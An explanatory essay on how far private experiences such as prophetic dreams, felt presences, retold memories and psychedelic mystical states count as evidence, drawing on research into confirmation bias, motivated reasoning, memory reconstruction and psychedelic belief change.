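The strength of this evidence depends on who is judging it. Someone who reads about a matching dream in the newspaper learns nearly nothing, because a city of a million would produce plenty of such stories whether or not dreams foretell anything. The brother didn't pick himself out of a crowd, but he also learns little if he is 70, because he has had about 50 years of adult dreams and a match in any of those years would have impressed him just as much. The chance of at least one match by coincidence alone was 84%,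 so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.2.

This result depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure, and nobody knows the true chance. If he would have been just as struck by the death of any of ten friends, at any time in the following week, the nightly chance of a match could be about 70 times as high, and more than nine people in ten would have one within a year. The chance would also be higher if he knew that his friend was ill, because worry makes people dream of a sick friend and sick friends are more likely to die. But a dream that included the right day and an unusual cause of death would match far less often by chance. If people wrote down their dreams beforehand and had many more of these detailed matches than coincidence predicts, that would be real evidence that some dreams foretell events.

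### Looking for confirmation

By now the widow has an idea she can test: the lamp flickers when her husband is there. So she watches the lamp on evenings when she feels his presence. An experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason shows what can go wrong with this seemingly sensible test.

In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would tell them whether each set fitted. They were to announce the rule only when highly confident. Many students guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. Wason said "yes" every time, so they became more confident. But his rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Only 6 of the 29 got it right without first announcing a wrong one.

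A set such as 1, 2, 3 would have revealed the mistake at once, because it fits Wason's rule but not the students' guess. The students rarely tried sets that their guess ruled out. Psychologists often cite this as an example of confirmation bias. Later researchers have repeatedly found that most people get the rule wrong at first.

Researchers disagree about whether the students in Wason's experiment were being irrational. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that it is usually reasonable to test cases where one expects a "yes". If a guess is too broad, such tests will soon produce a "no". The tests fail in Wason's task because his rule is unusually broad, so everything that fits a narrower guess also fits the rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people test ideas, but weaker evidence that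 people are trying to protect their ideas.

The widow's idea has the same weakness as the students' guesses. Perhaps the lamp has a loose connection and flickers on three evenings in ten, whether or not she feels her husband's presence. If she watches it only when she feels his presence, she will see plenty of flickers and never discover this. She would also need to watch it on evenings when she feels nothing, but she has no particular reason to do so. If it flickers on three in ten of those evenings too, the likelihood ratio of a flicker is 1.

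People may also remember experiences that matched later events better than those that didn't. In a 1993 study, Scott Madey and Thomas Gilovich had people read the diary of a student who was interested in whether dreams come true. Some of the dreams in it matched later events and others didn't, and readers remembered more of the ones that did. One likely reason is that a matching event, such as a phone call with bad news, reminds the dreamer of the dream, but because dreams have no deadline, there is no moment when one clearly fails to come true.

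In a 1992 meta-analysis, Charles Stangor and David McMillan found that, overall, people remember information that contradicts their expectations somewhat better than information that fits them. So people don't always forget a miss, and may remember it if it is surprising enough, for example when someone is certain that a plane will crash and it lands safely. They forget the unremarkable misses, which include most evenings when nothing happens.

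There is firmer evidence that people choose information that agrees with their views. In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009), William Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies and found a moderate preference for such information (d = 0.36). The widow is more likely to read about messages from the dead than about household wiring.

### Wanting it to be true

The participants in Wason's experiment didn't care which rule was right, but the widow wants her husband to be there. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a wish affects how people gather or weigh evidence. According to Gilovich, people ask whether they can believe a claim they like and whether they must believe a claim they dislike.

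In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people are more sceptical of unwelcome evidence. They had students dip a paper strip in their own saliva, supposedly to check for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some students thought this meant they were healthy, and others thought it meant they had the deficiency. Those who thought they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

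In a well-known experiment on motivated reasoning, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against it, and had them read about two studies of whether it deters murder. One study found that it did and the other that it didn't. The researchers swapped the studies' methods for half of the students, so neither conclusion always came with the better design. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing. They also said that reading the two studies had strengthened their original opinion.

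The finding that people judge information more favourably when it suits their views has held up well. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), a meta-analysis of 51 experiments by Ditto and colleagues, found this bias about equally in American liberals and conservatives judging political information. There is less support for the claim that unwelcome evidence pushes people further towards their original view. People may resist such evidence, but it seldom makes them more extreme, and Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no sign of this effect in three large survey experiments.

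Sceptics also favour evidence that fits their beliefs. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler asked parapsychologists and sceptics to judge reports of research on extrasensory perception. Both groups judged reports to be of higher quality when the results agreed with their existing beliefs. If the widow's daughter finds the idea of a ghost embarrassing or frightening, she may blame a draught without checking whether the window was open, even though that explanation is also a claim about the external world and needs evidence.

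Koehler also noted that such judgments can be rational. If a thermometer in London reads 45°C in April, it makes sense to suspect the thermometer, and someone who thinks ghosts are very improbable may reasonably suspect a study that found one. But they can't then count the study's supposed flaws as a further reason to doubt ghosts, because that would use the same low prior twice. Observers can't easily tell whether a person is relying on a low prior or on wishful thinking, and people who examine their own thinking for bias usually find none.

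Wanting something to be true doesn't make it false. A widow's longing for her husband affects how much her experience counts as evidence only if it raises her false-alarm rate, the chance that she believes he is present when he isn't. A determined sceptic who would explain away any experience has the opposite problem and would miss a real visit.

### Whether knowing about a bias helps

Reading about these biases does less to prevent them than one might hope. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 114 graduate students in psychology read a personality sketch of a student called Tom W. and ranked fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities or education, although humanities and education had about three times as many students. They expected predictions from the kind of test behind the sketch to be right only 23% of the time,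 but relied on the sketch anyway.

Trying to be objective doesn't seem to prevent this bias either. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment and asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. These students were about as biased as those who weren't asked. Another group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have made the same judgment if the study had come out the other way, and this reduced the bias considerably.

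Changing the task can also help. Ryan Tweney and colleagues (1980) found that encouraging people to look for counterexamples in Wason's task didn't make them more successful. People did much better when the researchers described the task as finding two rules, one for "DAX" sets and one for "MED" sets. Any set that didn't fit one rule fit the other, so people had a reason to try it. The widow could likewise keep track of both the evenings when she feels her husband's presence and the evenings when she doesn't.

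More intensive training has some lasting effect. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game that let them make biased judgments, then gave them feedback and practice. The training reduced several biases, including confirmation bias, by about a third immediately afterwards and about a quarter at least two months later. They measured this with written problems, so it is unclear how much the training would help someone who has just sensed her dead husband's presence in the room.

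More simply, the brother could write down each dream when he wakes up, along with what event would count as a match and by when it would have to happen. He might still be biased, but he could no longer loosen the criteria after the phone rings, and he would have a record of the dreams that matched nothing.

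## How memory and retelling change an experience

The brother's notebook would help in another way, by recording each dream before his memory of it had much time to change. Most private experiences leave no such record. When the widow tells her story at Christmas, she and her listeners can rely only on her memory.

Most of the experts asked reject the common belief that a memory of an event doesn't change once a person has formed it. In a 2011 survey of the US population, *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, 47.6% agreed with this belief. Of 16 experts, 15 disagreed and one was unsure.

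Psychologists describe remembering as reconstruction. The brain keeps only part of an experience. When a person recalls it, the brain combines what it kept with general knowledge, things the person has learned since, and what they believe now. The result is often roughly right, but people usually can't tell which parts came from the event itself.

Some of the gaps are there from the start, because people take in only part of what happens. *Perceptual Load Affects Eyewitness Accuracy and Susceptibility to Leading Questions* compared people who had a lot to look at with people who had less. A leading question about a red car's speed raised the average estimate from 30 to 40.5 km/h among those with less to look at, and from 22.7 to 71.9 km/h among those with more. Two other leading questions didn't show such a clear difference between the groups, but it makes sense that people would rely more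 on a hint when they remember fewer details themselves. The widow was alone at dusk and sensed something with no colour or sound, so she may have had very few details to remember.

### How a question changes the answer

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going, varying only the verb in the question. Students estimated 40.8 mph on average when the cars "smashed" into each other, 34.0 when they "hit" and 31.8 when they "contacted". The true speed made little difference to the estimates, which averaged 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two crashes at 40 mph.

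The students may have been unsure and picked a number to suit the verb. To find out whether the question could also change memory, Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film of a crash. They asked 50 how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with the verb "hit", and didn't ask the remaining 50 about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those who hadn't been asked about speed.

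The "smashed" group had also given higher speed estimates, and people expect glass to break in a fast crash. But even among students who gave similar estimates, the "smashed" group was more likely to remember glass. Among those who guessed 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group remembered it, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer concluded that what people perceive and what they learn afterwards can merge into one memory.

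FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction* lists only one attempt to replicate this famous experiment. It used a collision in sport and found no effect of wording. Zwaan, in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, describes plans to repeat the study in about 20 languages. He also says Loftus now recalls that the students may have heard glass breaking. If so, some of them had a better reason to report broken glass than textbooks suggest. That wouldn't explain the difference between the groups, though, because they all watched the same film.

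The evidence is much stronger for the general finding, called the misinformation effect, that misleading information after an event changes what people report about it. According to *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, researchers have replicated it in hundreds of studies. They still disagree about how much of the effect comes from changes in memory, since people may repeat a false detail because they think the experimenter wants them to. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) tested this with a video of a car accident and misleading statements from supposed fellow witnesses. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when people could bet points on their answers, which gave them a reason to be accurate.

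People who have been misled can still feel confident about what they remember. In *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, people answered 63% of questions correctly when they had received no relevant information after the event, and 37% when they had received misleading information. Yet their average confidence was higher when they had been misled (3.32 against 2.84). A warning beforehand kept accuracy at 59%, but people don't usually get one before they discuss an experience with friends.

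### Vivid memories of shocking news

Many people feel that they remember exactly where they were when they heard about a disaster. In 1977, Roger Brown and James Kulik called these "flashbulb memories" because they seem as detailed and permanent as a photograph. A vision or felt presence might leave a similar memory, since it is also surprising, emotional and important.

For *Phantom flashbulbs* (1992), Neisser and Harsch asked students to write down how they had heard about the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, first on the morning after it happened in 1986 and again about two and a half years later. One student first wrote that people had walked into a religion class and started talking about it, but later remembered watching television with a roommate when a news flash came on. Neisser and Harsch scored 44 such pairs of accounts from 0 to 7 for how well they matched. The average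 was just under 3, and a quarter of the students scored 0, yet the students' average confidence in their later accounts was about 4.2 out of 5.

The study didn't include ordinary memories for comparison, which might have fared even worse. For *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, Talarico and Rubin (2003) asked 54 students on 12 September 2001 to describe how they had heard about the previous day's terrorist attacks, and to recall an everyday event from the days before, such as a party. They asked again after 1, 6 or 32 weeks. Both kinds of memory lost consistent details and gained inconsistent ones at about the same rate. But students became less sure of their everyday memories, while their belief in the flashbulb memories stayed high. Students who had stronger physical reactions at first, such as a pounding heart or a knotted stomach, later believed their flashbulb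 memories more, but those memories weren't more consistent. Talarico and Rubin (2007), in *Flashbulb memories are special after all*, found the same pattern over a year.

The students also said they had thought and talked about the attacks far more than about the everyday event (5.23 versus 2.46 on a seven-point scale). This rehearsal didn't make their accounts noticeably more consistent. It may have helped keep the memories vivid, although the study can't separate the effect of rehearsal from that of emotion.

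Retelling can also correct mistakes. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes a ten-year study by William Hirst and colleagues, in which news coverage and conversation helped people correct errors about the attacks. Their memories of how they had heard the news had no such help. They forgot much of this in the first three years, after which their accounts stabilized and their confidence remained high. A private experience such as the widow's is even harder to correct, because there is no news coverage to check it against.

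Feelings may be especially hard to remember accurately. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Not so total recall* reports that, earlier in the same project, people remembered their emotional reactions to the attacks less well than where they had been or who had told them the news, but were still convinced that they remembered those emotions accurately.

### Remembering in the light of present beliefs

In 1997, the psychologist Linda Levine reported a study of Ross Perot's supporters. They described their feelings when he quit the US presidential race in July 1992, then tried to recall those feelings after the November election. Their memories were partly accurate, but had shifted towards feelings that fit their later view of his withdrawal. A widow who has come to see the presence as a comforting visit could similarly forget how much it frightened her.

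Names can also change how people remember what they saw. Loftus and Palmer cite a 1932 experiment in which people saw simple shapes with verbal labels and later drew them from memory. The drawings tended to look more like whatever the label named. If someone decides that a patch of light was an angel, they may well remember it as looking more like an angel each time they recall it.

People sometimes keep the new version of a memory even after seeing the old one. *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010) revisits the Challenger study, in which students also gave a spoken account in 1989 and discussed why it differed from their first one. The students thought the changed stories better captured the gist of the experience and better matched the picture in their minds. The 1989 versions contained less emotion than the earlier ones, and two coders judged them less interesting. This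 may be partly because the earlier accounts were written, but it is a reason to doubt that retelling always embellishes a story.

### Memories of events that never happened

The most disputed question in this field is whether suggestion can create a memory of a whole event. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told 24 people a false story about getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, and six of them came to remember all or part of it. In *Lost in the mall again* (2023), Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people in Ireland. A parent or other older relative supplied three true childhood events and confirmed that the participant had never been lost in this way. Participants then read about the three true events and the false one, wrote down what they remembered, and were interviewed twice, a week or two apart. The interviewers encouraged them with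 remarks such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".

Trained coders judged that 15% of people showed at least a partial memory of the false event in their written answers, 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. Most of these memories were partial, and only 8% of people had a full one. When asked directly, only 14% said they remembered the event. Another 52% believed it had happened but didn't remember it. Their belief was reasonable, since they thought a trusted relative had described the event.

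In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the transcripts of the people who supposedly had false memories. They looked for six details from the false story, such as crying and being found by an elderly woman. On average, people clearly recalled fewer than two. Of those with partial memories, 58% didn't recall being lost at all. About half of the accounts also contained details suggesting that the person might have been remembering a real occasion the relative had forgotten. After excluding doubtful cases, Andrews and Brewin put the rate of false memories at only 4%.

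Kimberley Wade, Loftus and colleagues replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that false memories should be expected to contain pieces of real ones, because people construct memories that way. Murphy and Greene also replied, in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?* (2025), and objected to counting details. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius explain in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (2025) that one of the six details was the child's age, which nobody with a full false memory had mentioned. Szojka, Block and La Rooy point out in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (2025) that coders on both sides often disagreed with one another, so neither 35% nor 4% is very secure.

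The 4% figure seems too strict for judging a story like the widow's, because a person can be badly wrong about an event without repeating most of what someone suggested. But the 35% figure includes many people who wouldn't themselves have said they remembered anything. Of the 105 people whose written answers included no memory of the event, 9 (about 9%) said at the end that they remembered it, which is probably the best measure of what the interviews added.

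Another experiment makes it hard to argue that all such memories are true. Drouin and colleagues describe a study in which 20 students each saw a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot air balloon. By the third interview, four had a clear memory of the ride and six had a partial one. Relatives would be much less likely to forget a balloon ride than a child getting lost for ten minutes.

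All these experiments used strong methods, including false evidence and repeated questioning. Szojka and colleagues add that it is harder to implant a memory of an implausible event. But people differ in what they find plausible, and someone whose friends all talk of visits from the dead may find such a visit easy to imagine. And a friend who asks the widow, "Did he touch your shoulder?" is suggesting only one extra detail of an evening she already remembers, not a whole new memory.

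### Memory under psychedelics

Doctors who gave patients LSD in the 1950s and 1960s reported that some relived their childhoods in great detail, and that some recalled being born or past lives. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* (Kangaslampi and Lietz, 2025) reviewed the research and found no evidence so far that psychedelics make memories more accurate or easier to recall. In one small study, psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, made happy memories more vivid and emotional. But psychedelics can also make people more suggestible and more certain, so a memory may seem better without being more accurate.

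Psychedelics also seem to affect two kinds of remembering differently. Recollection brings back details, such as where one met a person, while familiarity is only the feeling of having met them before. *Ayahuasca enhances the formation of hippocampal-dependent episodic memory* summarises experiments in which people learned material after taking psilocybin or MDMA. Their recollection was worse, but their sense of familiarity tended to be stronger. Kangaslampi and Lietz warn that people may later find new things familiar because those things resemble what they saw on the drug. Someone could therefore feel sure after a psychedelic experience that they recognise a place or a face, but have no details to check the feeling against.

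The ayahuasca study found no increase in false memories among experienced users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from South America. This is useful counter-evidence, but the study was observational, and experienced users may differ from people taking a psychedelic for the first time.

Memories that first appear during a psychedelic experience are especially hard to judge. In *Post-traumatic stress disorder symptoms following psychedelic use*, a 2026 survey, 12% of participants blamed their distress mainly on difficult memories that had resurfaced, often of childhood sexual abuse. Many of them had no earlier memory of the events, and on average they were only moderately certain that the new memories were true. *Questioning the recovery of dissociated traumatic memories under psilocybin* discusses similar cases from a treatment for anorexia. It accepts that the memories could be accurate but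 finds that the published cases don't establish this, and it advises therapists against confirming or dismissing such a memory without outside information.

### What people remember well

People often remember the main facts of an important event for years. *Flashbulb Memories in the Communication of the Diagnosis of Visual Impairment* asked mothers how a doctor had told them about their child's condition, then asked again ten years later. About 53% gave the same account almost word for word, and nearly all the others kept its meaning. In the lost-in-the-mall replication, 85% of people correctly picked out the false event once they knew that one was false. The widow is probably right that she felt a presence one evening in the months after her husband's death, even if she has the day or the weather wrong.

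Confidence can be informative too, if someone records it early. A 2017 review by John Wixted and Gary Wells found that highly confident eyewitnesses are usually right when police run the first lineup properly, with only one suspect, nobody who stands out and an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect. Later confidence is a poorer guide. In 1998, Wells and Amy Bradfield had people pick a suspect from photographs that didn't include the culprit, and told some of them, "Good, you identified the actual suspect." Those people later remembered being more certain when they chose. If the daughter replies, "Yes, that sounds just like Dad," her mother may later remember having recognised him at once.

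Researchers have tested confident lineup witnesses against known answers. Nobody can do this for the widow, so even her confidence on the first morning is weak evidence of who was there.

### Judging a story that has been retold

The lost-in-the-mall replication gives a rough idea of how much the timing of a report matters. In their first written answers, people remembered 75% of the true events and 15% of the false ones, so a memory reported then had a likelihood ratio of about 5. By the second interview, the totals had risen by 12 percentage points for true events and 20 for false ones. If these increases are all new memories, a memory that first appeared during the interviews had a ratio of 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6, which is slight evidence against the event.

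These numbers come from childhood events and depend on the coders' judgments, so they don't apply directly to a vision. The people in the study also began by writing down everything they could remember. If the widow said only one sentence at breakfast, a detail missing from it may be one she hadn't mentioned yet. But if she doesn't mention the smell of his pipe until Christmas, after a friend has said that the dead often announce themselves with a smell, the detail adds very little support to her story. It would add more if she had mentioned it at breakfast, before anyone asked.

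How people ask about an experience also matters. In Loftus and Palmer's experiment, false reports of glass were about 2.7 times as common (16 against 6) among people asked the "smashed" question as among those not asked about speed. If people who saw glass would say yes equally often with or without that question, the question divides the likelihood ratio of a "yes" by about 2.7. The daughter would do better to start with "What happened?" and write down the answer before asking whether it felt like Dad.

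A story that has stayed the same for twenty years may still be inaccurate, because it may have changed in the first year or two and then settled. If a widow thought she heard footsteps one evening and wrote to her sister about it that week, the letter is probably a better guide to what she experienced than the version she tells now. But the letter can't correct a mistake she made that evening, such as taking a creak for a footstep.

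## Mystical and psychedelic states as sources of belief

Some people draw conclusions about the whole of reality from a private experience. After prayer, meditation or a drug, they may be certain that all things are one, that matter is a form of consciousness, or that they have met God. Psychologists call an experience mystical when a person feels united with something greater and seems to learn a deep truth from it. Since the 1960s, researchers have induced mystical experiences with psychedelic drugs, which lets them ask people about their beliefs before and after.

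### William James's four marks

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the American philosopher and psychologist William James listed four marks of a mystical state. People can't adequately put it into words (ineffability), and it seems to give them knowledge (noetic quality). It seldom lasts more than an hour or two (transiency), and people feel as if their own will has stopped working or a higher power is holding them (passivity). James thought ineffability and noetic quality were enough to make a state mystical.

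Noetic quality matters most here because it leads people from the experience to a belief. Someone can feel blissful or lose track of time without concluding anything about the universe. James wrote of "states of insight into depths of truth unplumbed by the discursive intellect". Jylkkä (2024), in *Naturalism and the hard problem of mysticism in psychedelic science*, quotes the psychiatrist Walter Pahnke, who called the white light he experienced during his first LSD trip "absolutely self validating and something worth staking your life on". Jylkkä points out that noetic quality is the feeling that an insight is true, not part of the insight's content, so it could accompany very different insights.

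James knew that a feeling of insight could accompany nonsense. In "On Some Hegelisms" (1882), he described filling sheet after sheet with phrases while intoxicated with nitrous oxide (laughing gas). They seemed supremely rational at the time, but he admitted that a sober reader would find them "meaningless drivel". Twenty years later, he still couldn't help thinking that these experiences had some metaphysical significance.

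James thought that mystical states usually are, and have a right to be, authoritative for the people who have them, but that nobody else has a duty to accept what mystics report. He added that such states show ordinary waking consciousness to be only one kind among several, so it can't be the sole judge of what to believe. He defended the mystic's right by arguing that everyone's beliefs about the world rest on what they perceive through the senses, and that mystical experiences are just as direct for mystics. But he also noted that people with delusions can have the same sense of enormous importance, and he concluded that outsiders should test mystics' claims like any others.

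William James held that mystical states are rightly authoritative for the people who have them, but that nobody else has a duty to accept them uncritically. It is hard to accept both claims. A mystic does have better evidence than her listeners, since she knows that she isn't lying and remembers more than she can say. But if delusions can feel equally authoritative, that is a problem for her as well as for them, because the chance of such an experience occurring when its content is false is the same whoever is judging it. James was surely right that mystics find their experiences authoritative, but whether they have a right to do so depends partly on whether people may trust how things seem until they find a reason not to.

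### Inducing and scoring mystical states

Most researchers who study mystical states identify them with the Mystical Experience Questionnaire, which draws on features that the philosopher Walter Stace found in the writings of mystics from many traditions. In the current version, people rate 30 items from 0 to 5. The items fall into four groups: mystical feelings (including unity, sacredness and noetic quality), positive mood, transcendence of time and space, and ineffability. Researchers usually count an experience as "complete" if it scores at least 60% of the maximum in every group.

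A high score shows only that someone felt they had met ultimate reality. Jylkkä (2021), in *Reconciling Mystical Experiences with Naturalistic Psychedelic Science*, accepts the criticism that asking about sacredness and "ultimate reality" can affect how people interpret their experience, and is especially concerned about atheist participants.

The questionnaire goes back to an experiment Pahnke ran on Good Friday in 1962. *Secular Mysticism* (2026) describes how 20 Protestant divinity students took capsules in the basement of a Boston chapel while listening to the service upstairs. Half received psilocybin. The others received nicotinic acid, a vitamin that makes the skin flush, so they might think they had taken the drug. The psilocybin group reported far more features of mystical experience. But everyone could soon tell who had taken what, and some of the group leaders had taken psilocybin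 too. About 25 years later, Rick Doblin interviewed seven of the psilocybin group, and all of them still thought the experience had been genuinely mystical. He also found that one student had needed a tranquilliser, which Pahnke hadn't reported.

Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a more careful experiment in 2006. They recruited 36 adults who had never taken a psychedelic and who, as *Chaplains in Psychedelic Assisted Therapy* (2026) notes, were religiously or spiritually active. Each volunteer took a high dose of psilocybin in one session and the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) in another. Volunteers didn't know which drug they were getting, except for six who took the stimulant twice before an openly labelled psilocybin session. After psilocybin, 22 of the 36 (61%) had a complete mystical experience, compared with 4 (11%) after methylphenidate. Two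 months later, 67% rated the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. About 31% had felt strong or extreme fear during it.

In 2011 the same laboratory gave 18 people a placebo and four different doses of psilocybin on separate days. Mystical experiences became more common as the dose rose, and 72% of the participants had a mystical experience at one or both of the two highest doses.

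The setting and the choice of volunteers probably contributed to these results. In *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health* (2023), only about 30% of people who had taken psilocybin outside a laboratory rated the experience, a few weeks later, among the ten most meaningful of their lives. Four volunteers had a complete mystical experience on a stimulant, which also suggests that a comfortable room, music and high expectations can sometimes be enough to produce one.

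### What people believe afterwards

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people before and after a psychedelic ceremony about their beliefs on the fundamental nature of reality, especially physicalism, the view that everything is physical, including the mind. Four weeks after the ceremony, people had moved away from physicalism (d = 0.33), and the shift was larger after six months (d = 0.46). Both shifts were larger among people taking a psychedelic for the first time (d = 0.53 and 0.73). Although 866 people took part, the main comparisons cover only 122, and people whose views had changed may have been more willing to keep answering.

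The other people at the ceremony may have influenced participants' beliefs, as well as the drug. Those who felt more emotionally in tune with others there tended to shift their beliefs further, though how much further depended on how readily they usually went along with their peers. Someone who comes to believe that "all is one" among people who already believe it may have learned it from them.

To separate the effect of the drug from that of the ceremony, Timmermann and colleagues also used data from a trial of 59 people with depression. The 30 who received psilocybin moved away from physicalism (d = 0.45), while the 29 who received escitalopram, a standard antidepressant, didn't change significantly (d = 0.2). The difference between the groups was significant only by a one-tailed test (p = 0.041), which counts differences in just the predicted direction. By the more usual two-tailed test,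 p would be about 0.08. The trial is therefore weak evidence that psilocybin itself changes beliefs.

Surveys that ask people to recall their earlier beliefs have found much bigger changes. In one, 36% of people said they had been non-believers before a psychedelic experience, and only 13% said they were afterwards. But the researchers had advertised it as a survey about belief change, so people whose beliefs hadn't changed had little reason to respond.

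Some of the same researchers later avoided this problem. For *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status* (2024), Nayak, White and colleagues recruited people who already planned to take psilocybin, using an advertisement that didn't mention beliefs. Among the 657 who answered both before taking it and two to three months after, the share of non-believers went from 24.4% to 25.4%, and the share of believers from 46.1% to 46.6%. Views about physicalism didn't change significantly overall, and people with higher mystical-experience scores didn't change their beliefs more than others.

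People did come to attribute consciousness more widely, though. On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement that some insects can have conscious experience rose from 0.85 to 1.38, and agreement that plants can rose from 0.64 to 0.95. An earlier survey, *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* (Nayak and Griffiths, 2022), found much larger changes in the same direction. Nayak and colleagues noticed that people recalling their earlier views gave lower "before" ratings than people who answered beforehand. Those looking back may have remembered themselves as more sceptical than they had been, much as Ross Perot's supporters misremembered their feelings about his withdrawal. Or perhaps the earlier survey attracted people who had started out more sceptical.

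The 2024 study had no control group, and most of the nearly 8,000 people who enrolled dropped out. Only about one in seven participants was taking a psychedelic for the first time, and those people did move somewhat away from physicalism. Together, the studies suggest that a psychedelic can shift some people's view of reality, particularly when they take it for the first time and are among people who hold the view they shift toward. They also suggest that dramatic conversions are much rarer than retrospective surveys imply.

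### Meeting entities on DMT

People who take DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic and an ingredient of ayahuasca, often report meeting beings that seem to have minds of their own. *Computational spirits* (Mago, Deane and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of 2,561 people who reported such an encounter. The most prominent emotions were love, kindness and joy, though 41% felt fear. Sixty-nine percent said they received a message, and more than half of those who had been atheists before the encounter no longer were. Most respondents also thought the entity existed in a real but different dimension and continued to exist after the encounter.

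Because the survey included only people who had met an entity, it can't show how often DMT leads to such encounters. Other sources give very different rates. Entities appeared in 45% of 3,778 trip reports posted on Reddit, but in 34 of 36 experiences that people described to researchers soon after taking the drug. The beings included gods, aliens, insect-like creatures, jesters and "machine elves".

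Mago and colleagues propose that if DMT makes perceptions less predictable, the brain may attribute them to someone else. This is similar to the explanation for why the robot made people feel a presence behind them. They have not yet tested the model directly, and they say it leaves open whether the entities exist.

Nineteen percent of the survey's respondents, nearly 500 people, said they had received a prediction about the future. This finding stands out because other people could check such predictions. Like the brother's dreams, they could be real evidence if people wrote them down before the events, but anonymous recollections can't show how many came true.

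### How psychedelics might produce false insights

*An integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics* (McGovern and colleagues, 2024) explains how a psychedelic could make a false idea feel like a revelation. The explanation combines laboratory findings with a theory of how the brain works, so some of its steps have much better evidence than others.

The process begins when the drug loosens beliefs that a person normally holds firmly. This idea comes from *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019), which proposes that psychedelics reduce the weight the brain gives to its high-level expectations. In *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) tested it by giving 11 healthy people 1 mg of psilocybin and, four weeks later, 25 mg. People became less confident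 in negative beliefs about themselves after the larger dose but not the smaller one. This is direct evidence of loosening, but from very few people, and a belief such as "I am a failure" may behave differently from a belief about the universe.

When old beliefs loosen, memories, thoughts and sensations can combine in unusual ways. McGovern and colleagues suggest that people then have sudden insights more often, and that these feel more intense. People who take psychedelics often report insights, but the idea that loosened beliefs cause them is a conjecture.

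Next, the feeling of insight makes the new idea seem true, as it did in the anagram experiments. Those participants were sober, but it is reasonable to expect the same effect under psilocybin, and it might be stronger.

Finally, the idea becomes a lasting belief as the drug wears off. The setting and other people can influence what that idea is. Earlier experiments found that LSD makes people more suggestible, and the ceremony study linked belief change to feeling in tune with the group. Neither finding shows that the resulting beliefs were false.

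The model therefore explains how false insights could arise but doesn't show how common they are. A psychedelic could produce more true insights as well as many more false ones, and the strength of an insight as evidence depends on the balance between them. Suppose that when people are sober, 45% of their true ideas and 5% of their false ones come with an "Aha!". The likelihood ratio of the feeling is then 9. If the drug raises these rates to 90% and 60%, people will have twice as many true insights, but the ratio will fall to 1.5, so each insight will be much weaker evidence. These numbers are invented, but researchers could find real ones by giving people misleading anagrams after either psilocybin or a placebo, though the results might not apply to ideas about the universe.

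### Does a brain cause discredit the experience?

James used the term "medical materialism" for dismissing mystical experiences because drugs or unusual brain activity can cause them. His example was someone who explains away Saint Paul's vision on the road to Damascus as an epileptic seizure. He objected that all states of mind depend on the body, including a scientist's theories and an atheist's doubts. If a brain cause were enough to discredit an experience, nobody could trust any experience, including the widow's sight of a chair that is really there.

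A better argument depends on whether the cause would have produced the same belief even if the belief were false. The widow's sight of her chair passes this test, since she would notice if someone moved it. At Johns Hopkins, by contrast, volunteers' experiences depended heavily on whether they took psilocybin or methylphenidate, and nothing suggests that ultimate reality differed between those sessions. If psilocybin would make people feel that all is one whether or not it is, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1. This doesn't show that the belief is false, but it is what philosophers call a defeater, a reason that cancels or weakens the support an experience would otherwise give to a belief.

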